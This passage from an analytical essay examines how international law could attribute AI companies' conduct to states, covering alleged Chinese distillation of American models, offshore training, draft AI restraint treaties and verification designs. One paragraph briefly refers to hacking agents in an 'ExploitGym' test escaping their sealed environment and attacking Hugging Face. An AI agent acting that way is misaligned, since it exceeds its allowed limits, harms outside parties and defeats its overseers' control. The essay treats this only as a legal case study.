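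California is part of the United States for the purposes of state responsibility, as Arizona was in Germany's case. Washington could therefore cite the suit as evidence that American authorities enforce the law against AI companies. But *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". An accuser could cite this and ask why no American authority had acted before July. The quotation would not settle the matter, because it is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have been able to foresee an attack that regulators could not.

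The European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been making enquiries. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. However, it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could dispute whether the Act covers an internal experiment.

The federal government, not California or the Commission, would have to answer to the other parties to a treaty. The Commission's work would not count as American supervision. California's work would count, but the state did not sue until four months after the attack. A regulator that could have stopped the test beforehand would be much better evidence of due diligence.

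### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT. The companies allegedly shared premium accounts among teams of developers and used grey-market proxy services to hide where requests came from. Paganini (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that Moonshot allegedly switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

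Chinese developers have almost certainly trained models on the outputs of American models, because some have published papers about it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, cites researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described a similar method in April 2025.

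The allegations of fraud and the scale of the practice are harder to check. Just Security reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it has access to the account records. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

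None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials responded on their behalf. The commerce ministry had already said on 27 July, in a statement translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the accusations against Moonshot lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

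On 9 September the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

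These statements do not make the companies' conduct China's own, because calling a technique normal neither acknowledges what the companies did nor adopts it.

### Awareness, benefit and direction

The American agencies wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they did not accuse China of directing the companies. The Next Web makes the same point and notes that the wording is hedged. A reporter's paraphrase in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* was that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

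Reuters reached a similar conclusion after reviewing Chinese government documents. In them, the government encourages distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for factories, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. Issuing such documents is an act of the Chinese state. But encouraging a technique that is legal and common elsewhere does not breach any obligation, and it is not an instruction to open fraudulent accounts.

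China probably benefits from the distillation. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Chinese organisations use or propose to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. That would not make the distillation China's act, because a state can benefit from something it did not order. It would be much easier to attribute the distillation to China if a Chinese military institute had sent the requests itself.

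The United States would also have trouble showing that China had broken an obligation. According to Defense One (2026), the agencies described the companies as gaining unauthorised access, but an AI developer's terms of use are a contract with its customers and do not bind China. The nearest promise between the two governments is their 2015 agreement on online theft of trade secrets. To rely on it, the United States would have to show that answers sold to customers are trade secrets, and that China knowingly supported the theft rather than merely being aware of it.

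American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. If a treaty had obliged China to stop the practice, China might not have been able to claim ignorance after that meeting.

The treaty would also have to define the distillation it prohibits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, has defended distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American companies also use distillation to make smaller models, so a total ban would put both countries in breach.

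So far the United States has mostly relied on steps that do not require a finding against China. The agencies advised AI companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. This requires no proof of who is behind an account, but an innocent customer could unknowingly pay for bad answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on its export blacklist over distillation.

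### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

On 22 July Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia GB300 chips to get around American export controls. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) described the claim in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. The published evidence is thin, but the arrangement is plausible, because a Chinese company that rents chips abroad can train a model without anyone smuggling a chip into China.

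Such an arrangement can involve many countries. Suppose a Chinese AI company has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, as Alibaba does, and its managers and engineers work in Beijing. Its Singapore subsidiary rents servers from a Thai data centre, and the engineers start a training run there over the internet. If an AI restraint agreement prohibited the run, several governments could do something about it:

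| Connection | Government | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's place of incorporation | Britain, through the Cayman Islands | Demand company records |
| The subsidiary's place of incorporation | Singapore | Examine the rental contract and order the subsidiary to end it |
| The parent's managers | China | Order them to stop the run |
| The servers | Thailand | Inspect the building, cut the power or seize the chips |
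| The engineers | China | Question them and search their computers |

**Place of incorporation** is easy to prove but may reveal little about who runs a company. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company with mostly Belgian shareholders as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada. The case concerned which state could bring a claim on the company's behalf, not which state had to control it, but it suggests that the subsidiary would normally count as Singaporean. There would be no servers or engineers to inspect in the Cayman Islands.

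Ownership suggests who makes the decisions, but a company can hide it, as the dispute over Megaspeed shows. An agreement would also have to specify how much ownership matters. A test of effective control by nationals, like the one in the Law of the Sea Convention, would extend China's duties to the Singapore subsidiary.

**The location of the servers** determines who may use force to stop the run. Neither China nor the United States could send inspectors into the Thai building without Thailand's consent. But until another government gave it evidence, Thailand could plausibly say it did not know of a violation. The owner of a data centre can see that a tenant is using a lot of power, but not necessarily which model the tenant is training or whether an agreement prohibits it.

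**The location of the staff** might affect China's obligations. If the engineers give their commands from Beijing, part of the prohibited work takes place on Chinese territory, and China would have difficulty arguing that the project was entirely foreign. If the engineers moved to Singapore, China would have a duty only if the agreement covered its nationals abroad. A clause copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover the engineers but not necessarily the company.

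None of these connections makes the training run a state's act. They show which governments had the power to intervene, and the agreement would determine which of them had a duty to. Thailand and China could both be in breach, each for its own failure, but each would also have an excuse to wait for the other to act. If Thailand had not joined the agreement, it would have no duty under it, and companies could choose to operate there for that reason, much as mining companies might choose a lax sponsoring state.

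China would struggle to claim that a Singapore subsidiary was beyond its reach, since it made Meta undo the purchase of Manus. The United States, though not part of the example, would also have some influence because it could refuse to license more chips for the data centre.

### Are Chinese AI companies arms of the state?

An accuser could avoid much of this analysis by treating every large Chinese AI company as part of the Chinese state. The best argument for doing so is Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. A company asked for such help would probably have to comply and might have to keep the request secret.

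A law that obliges companies to obey state requests does not prove that the state made one. If a Chinese intelligence agency told Moonshot to extract data from Claude, the extraction would be China's act. Without such an instruction, it would be Moonshot's own. The laws make secret instructions more plausible, and perhaps harder to discover, but do not remove the need to prove them. They also do not give the companies the kind of governmental authority Article 5 requires.

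To show that Moonshot was in effect a state organ, an accuser would have to prove that it depended completely on the state. Its finances are evidence against this. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion, and its backers include Alibaba. Its annual recurring revenue was over $200 million, and the American companies Cursor and DoorDash used its models. Such a company has obvious reasons of its own to copy the abilities of a better model.

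Chinese companies also disagree about distillation. According to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026), ByteDance, which created TikTok, banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023. *The Information* reported that the ban was partly meant to avoid trouble with Washington. A Chinese journalist disputes this motive in an account described in Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but in either one ByteDance made its own decision about a technique that the Chinese government encourages.

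This is good evidence that the companies run their ordinary business for themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that they could refuse a direct order. The founders of Manus also followed their own interests when they sold to an American buyer, and Beijing overruled them. These companies are more accurately described as private firms that the state can direct when it chooses, so an accuser has to prove that the state did so in the particular case.

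### American laboratories with government contracts

A Chinese official could make the same accusation about American companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. American law can also compel companies to help. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' under the Defense Production Act, and it can require communications companies to hand over foreign targets' messages under surveillance law. The White House has publicly defended Anthropic against Moonshot, and China's commerce ministry has publicly defended Moonshot against the White House.

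A contract to supply a model to the army would not make OpenAI or Anthropic an arm of the United States either, because it does not show who directs the company's other research. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's refusal, like ByteDance's ban, suggests that the company makes its own decisions.

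The United States and China differ mainly in how easily a company can resist a government order. An American company can challenge an order in an independent court, often in public, which would be much harder for a Chinese company. A secret instruction is therefore more likely to come to light in the United States, although classified contracts can hide a good deal there too. This affects how much an accuser can prove, but the legal test is the same for both countries.

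A contract would matter most if the breach happened during the contracted work. Suppose the Pentagon had commissioned the ExploitGym test to measure how well the agents could hack. The United States could say that it had asked for a lawful test in a sealed environment and that the attack on Hugging Face clearly went beyond this. An accuser could reply that escape is an obvious risk when a customer orders a test of hacking agents, so the attack was incidental to the mission. A tribunal would need the contract, its safety conditions and any messages in which officials approved the test environment.

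## How an AI agreement could assign responsibility

Investigators can often show what a company did but not that a government ordered it. Negotiators could make an AI restraint agreement depend less on that proof by settling in advance what a government owes the other parties when a company breaks the rules. The published drafts require governments to stop private violations, but leave open when a violation counts as the government's own act and who must repair the harm.

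### What the drafts require of governments

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Their text would make governments control private activity in several ways:

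- **Training:** Each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs" above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the calculations in a training run). It must also report smaller runs above 10²² FLOP before they start.
- **Chips:** Each party must "ensure" that every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility. For smaller sets of chips, it promises only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters.
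- **Research:** Each party "shall prohibit and prevent Banned Research by any entity within its jurisdiction". A domestic agency must be able to penalise those who do such research.
- **Discovery:** A party that "discovers" a training run over the limit must report it and halt it.

A tribunal could read these verbs differently. A government can hardly "permit" something it knows nothing about. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice read a duty to "prevent" as a duty to make reasonable efforts, and the seabed judges read "ensure" similarly. A government with good laws and diligent inspectors might therefore comply even if a company secretly trained a forbidden model. The chip clause could be stricter, because it specifies where every cluster must be, not just what the government must do. Drafters who want a guarantee should write that a party is in breach whenever an undeclared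 cluster exists, whatever precautions it took.

The draft has no article on attribution or reparation. It presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, but this concerns a project's purpose, not who is responsible for it.

The presumption matters most for the draft's "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A party may take them as a last resort on "credible evidence" that a "State or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Under the presumption, a company's unauthorised training run could be enough evidence of that aim. A party could then bomb the company's data centre without showing that the host state had done anything wrong.

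The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. That promise is legally doubtful, because the UN Charter's ban on the use of force prevails over other treaties. It also does not bind states outside the agreement. The attacker would decide whether its own evidence was credible, and the treaty's governing council would review that decision only after the attack.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the book's draft treaty, published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American non-profit where the book's authors work. Its rules on private training runs and chip clusters are almost the same, and its articles on training, chips, inspections and disputes add no rule on attribution. The main change is who judges violations. In the book's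 draft, a council of 15 states decides by majority whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site and whether a party has broken the treaty. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus.

As written, the agreement would let either country block an inspection of its own companies or a finding against itself. Any party could still take Protective Actions on its own judgement. An accuser that failed to get a finding from the council could therefore use sanctions, sabotage or force, but there would be no agreed statement of who had done what.

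The later draft is clearer about companies that spread their work over several countries. Its commentary describes a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues want each state to be responsible for stopping the part that happens in its own jurisdiction. If a Chinese company trained a model through its Singapore subsidiary on Thai servers, none of the three governments could then excuse itself by waiting for the others to act.

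The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, offers less guidance on private breaches. Developers above a computing threshold would need audits, and governments would have to pause a model if AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) found its risks unacceptable. States "will bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", which most naturally means that they must enforce the treaty's rules. This does not make a company's secret training run an act of the state, and the proposal has no rule on attribution or reparation.

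The proposal would ideally cover both civilian and military models, so a government could not defend a prohibited run by citing an exception for its military.

Unlike these proposals, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty, and Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding one on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on computing power. Its obligations apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other private actors, but can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence. It has no special rule for attributing a company's conduct to a state, so the general law would apply.

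### Reporting as a clue to who is to blame

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check compliance with rules on the use of thousands of AI chips. They ask whether a cloud provider or its customer is at fault, and whether a company's violation is "government-backed".

One proposal would require cloud providers and host governments to report violations. Providers can monitor their own machines and governments can monitor their own territory, so each should usually notice a violation before international inspectors do. If a provider reports a customer, this suggests the customer is to blame. If the provider stays silent, it may be complicit, as may a government that fails to report a company.

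As in *Corfu Channel*, such an inference can show that a government knew about a violation, but not that it directed it.

A government's silence is also stronger evidence against it when the unreported cluster is large. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government that failed to report a site with 60,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need a good explanation, while failing to report 50 chips in a warehouse would be very weak evidence against it.

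A guilty government could also abuse the system by reporting its own proxy as soon as it learned that inspectors were coming. To guard against this, an agreement could require governments to keep dated records of every tip and inspection. Investigators could then compare the date of the report with when officials first had the information, much as the German parliament did over Rabta.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking compliance, three of which are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These technical methods can help show what the chips did, but not whether a minister approved it. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They are much more useful for attribution, because the people who know about an undeclared cluster may include the officials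 who ordered it, along with suppliers and finance staff.

Both treaty drafts protect whistleblowers and treat retaliation against them as a separate violation. However, to prevent misconduct, the later draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews with inspectors, and a researcher is unlikely to accuse a ministry while one of its officials is present.

### Responding to ambiguous evidence

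Inspectors will often find something suspicious that has a possible innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues list five responses, in order of severity:

1. **Clarification:** The accuser asks for an explanation. Standing commissions of experts have handled such requests in arms control.
2. **Focused investigation:** Inspectors examine the suspicious company, site or employees more intensively than they could afford to examine everyone.
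3. **More intrusive checks:** With the accused's cooperation, inspectors use methods that the agreement would not normally allow. They might eventually read a company's code themselves.
4. **Precautionary pauses:** In an extreme case, the accuser demands that the other side switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. **Partial penalties:** The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or a penalty that follows only with some probability.

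Clarification takes little effort, but it must be quick to be useful. Both treaty drafts give the accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten days.

A precautionary pause stops any violation on the clusters that are switched off, whoever is behind it, but it doesn't affect hidden clusters. A rival could also demand pauses just to hold back the other side's AI industry. An agreement could discourage this by making the accuser pay for a pause if the investigation finds no violation.

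Partial penalties are meant to stop a party from splitting one large violation into several small ones that are each too ambiguous to punish. The general law provides no basis for them. Being 40 percent sure of a breach does not entitle a government to a proportionally milder countermeasure, because even a mild one is unlawful if no breach occurred. Unless the agreement expressly authorised partial penalties, governments would have to limit themselves to unfriendly but lawful steps such as cutting aid. The mathematical model of cyberattacks suggests that mild penalties could even weaken deterrence if governments used them instead of stronger ones.

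The accused government may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could presume that the refusal hides a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define refusal itself as a violation. Making refusal a violation seems fairer, because a government might keep inspectors out of a site to protect an unrelated military secret. Under a presumption, it could then be held responsible for an AI project that never existed.

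### Four designs

**General law only.** The agreement could limit what "parties" do and leave responsibility for private companies' conduct to the International Law Commission's rules. The best argument for this is that one firm could not easily cause the agreement to collapse. If a company built an illegal cluster without state involvement, its government would not be in breach, so the other parties would have no legal excuse to abandon their own limits. The agreement would also be easier to negotiate, since governments would not be promising to control anyone.

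The main weakness is that the accuser would have to prove that the state instructed, directed or effectively controlled the violator. Governments that wanted to cheat could use companies as proxies. Even honest governments would have an incentive not to investigate suspicious companies, because they might learn something that obliged them to act, and without investigating they could truthfully say that they did not know.

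**A duty to prevent.** Governments could instead promise to take reasonable steps against private violations, as most of the clauses in the treaty drafts would probably require. A government that did nothing would then be in breach even if nobody could prove it had ordered the violation, but one that inspected carefully and was still deceived by a company would not.

But poor enforcement would be hard to prove, as it is under the seabed rules, and governments would still have an incentive not to look for violations if their duty began only when officials knew of one. Negotiators could reduce both problems by listing minimum measures, such as a register of clusters, a set number of inspections a year and a criminal law like the one Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. A state that failed to adopt a listed measure would then be in breach for that reason alone, though it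 might still carry out the inspections badly.

A party could accept strict responsibility for the conduct of every company under its jurisdiction, as states do in space on the usual reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The best argument for this is that it would largely end plausible deniability and give governments a strong reason to supervise companies.

The main weakness of treating every violation by a company as a breach by its government is that a rogue firm could wreck the treaty, since a serious breach could allow the other side to suspend it. This would be a constant danger because the treaty drafts set the limit for undeclared clusters so low, at sixteen H100 chips. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a company opposed to the agreement could put its own country in breach for a little more than that.

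A government that regretted joining might welcome a foreign company's breach as an excuse to suspend the agreement. Suspension could be much quicker than withdrawal, which under the book's draft requires a party to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its larger chip clusters.

An agreement could provide that if a government promptly reports a violation and ends it, the other parties may demand reparation but may not suspend the treaty. This could make governments less reluctant to report violations.

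An agreement could impose **duties that apply whoever is to blame**. A government would have to report a violation, admit inspectors and repair the harm, even if it had known nothing about the violation. The drafts already contain the first two duties. A party must report and halt any prohibited run it discovers, and must give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

An AI agreement would have to expressly require states to repair breaches by private actors, because under general international law a state owes reparation only for its own wrongful acts. For an illegal training run, repair could mean switching off the cluster, accounting for every chip, and deleting the model and all copies under supervision.

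The best argument for this design is that the dangerous activity can end before anyone has settled who ordered it. Breaches would also be easy to prove, since it would be clear whether inspectors got in by the deadline. An innocent government could protect itself by cooperating.

The main weakness is leniency. If a government ordered the cluster and then cooperated once inspectors found it, it would owe no more than one that a company had deceived. Cheating might be worth the risk if the worst outcome were losing the chips and the model. Repair may also be impossible if somebody has already copied the model to another country.

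If a party must report only the runs it "discovers", it could again have an incentive not to look for them. Domestic law could partly address this by requiring companies and cloud providers to report to the international agency as well as to their own government. Scholefield and colleagues would require providers to tell a designated authority how much computing power each customer uses, though only to the best of their ability.

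### A worked example

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared cluster at a private company. All the figures in this example are invented. From what it already knows about the country, the accusing government starts with these estimates:

- a 20 percent chance that the company's government directed the violation
- a 30 percent chance that it knew and tolerated the violation
- a 50 percent chance that it did not know.

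The inspectors ask to see the company's other sites, and the ministry keeps them waiting past the deadline. It might do this by objecting to individual inspectors, since both treaty drafts require the accused party to approve the team. The accuser puts the chance of such a delay at 80 percent if the government directed the violation, 60 percent if it tolerated it and 20 percent if it knew nothing. Innocent governments sometimes delay too, for instance to protect trade secrets.

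In 100 cases like this one, the government would have directed the violation in 20, tolerated it in 30 and not known about it in 50. It would delay in 16 of the 20 cases it directed (80 percent), 18 of the 30 it tolerated and 10 of the 50 it did not know about, for a total of 44. If a government delays, the chance that it directed the violation is therefore 16 out of 44, or about 36 percent. The chance that it tolerated the violation is about 41 percent, and the chance that it did not know is about 23 percent.

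The delay has made the government look much less innocent, but direction is still less likely than toleration. What the accuser can do depends on the design:

| Design | What the accuser must show | Chance that this is true | What the accuser may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law only | The government directed the violation | 36% | End voluntary cooperation; a countermeasure would probably be unlawful |
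| Duty to prevent | The government directed the violation or failed to take reasonable steps | At least 77% | Demand closure and bring a claim; a countermeasure would still be risky |
| Strict responsibility | The company had the cluster and belongs to the state | Almost certain | Demand closure and reparation, take proportionate countermeasures and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend the agreement |
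| Duties that apply whoever is to blame | The ministry missed the deadline | Almost certain | Demand access, a shutdown and repair, and take proportionate countermeasures over the delay |

If only general law applied, an accuser who took countermeasures would be in the wrong in almost two out of three such cases. If the agreement added a duty to prevent violations, the state would be responsible whether it directed the violation or tolerated it, and the combined chance of those is 77 percent. The chance that the state is responsible could be higher still, because a government that did not know about the violation may have been careless. A court would still hesitate to condemn a state on these odds, especially since the accuser chose the starting figures.

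Under strict responsibility, the accuser would be right that the state had breached the agreement but could easily overreact, because there is a 23 percent chance that the government did not know about the cluster. If the accuser suspended the agreement, a company's actions would have ended limits that both governments might have wanted to keep.

The starting estimates matter a great deal. The table shows how the same delay looks to a government that trusts the accused and to one that does not:

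| Accuser | Before the delay: directed / tolerated / unknown | After the delay | Directed or tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5% / 15% / 80% | 14% / 31% / 55% | 45% |
| As in the example | 20% / 30% / 50% | 36% / 41% / 23% | 77% |
| Suspicious | 50% / 30% / 20% | 65% / 29% / 6% | 94% |

An ally and a rival could therefore see the same delay and honestly disagree about whether the government had probably broken its duty to prevent. The delay also adds little for an accuser who needs near certainty. If toleration and ignorance stay in the ratio of three to five, the delay raises the chance of direction above 50 percent only if the accuser started at about 30 percent or higher. To reach 95 percent, the accuser must already have been about 89 percent sure of direction.

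The delay is weak evidence that the government directed the violation, because a government that only tolerated it is almost as likely to keep inspectors out. The accuser needs evidence that distinguishes direction from toleration, such as a whistleblower's record of a ministry paying for the chips. Suppose the chance of finding such a record is 50 percent if the government directed the violation, 5 percent if it tolerated it and 1 percent if it did not know. Finding the record then raises the chance of direction from 36 to about 89 percent.

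The agreement can also change how strongly a delay suggests guilt. If missing the deadline is a breach with serious consequences, innocent governments will take more care to meet it. Suppose only 5 percent of them delay, and guilty governments behave as before. The chance that a delaying government did not know about the cluster then falls from 23 to about 7 percent. Guilty governments might stop delaying as well, which would make a delay weaker evidence of guilt, but inspectors would get in sooner.

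An innocent government gains a lot from admitting inspectors on time. In the original example, if the ministry does so, the chance that it directed the violation falls from 20 to about 7 percent, and the chance that it did not know rises from 50 to about 71 percent.

These figures are a reason to combine the designs. Duties to report, admit inspectors and repair any harm would apply from the first day, when nobody can know who gave the orders. A duty of prevention, with a list of minimum measures, would cover governments that ignored violations. Negotiators could then reserve suspension of the whole agreement for cases where the accuser proves that the government directed the violation, or where the government refuses to end it.
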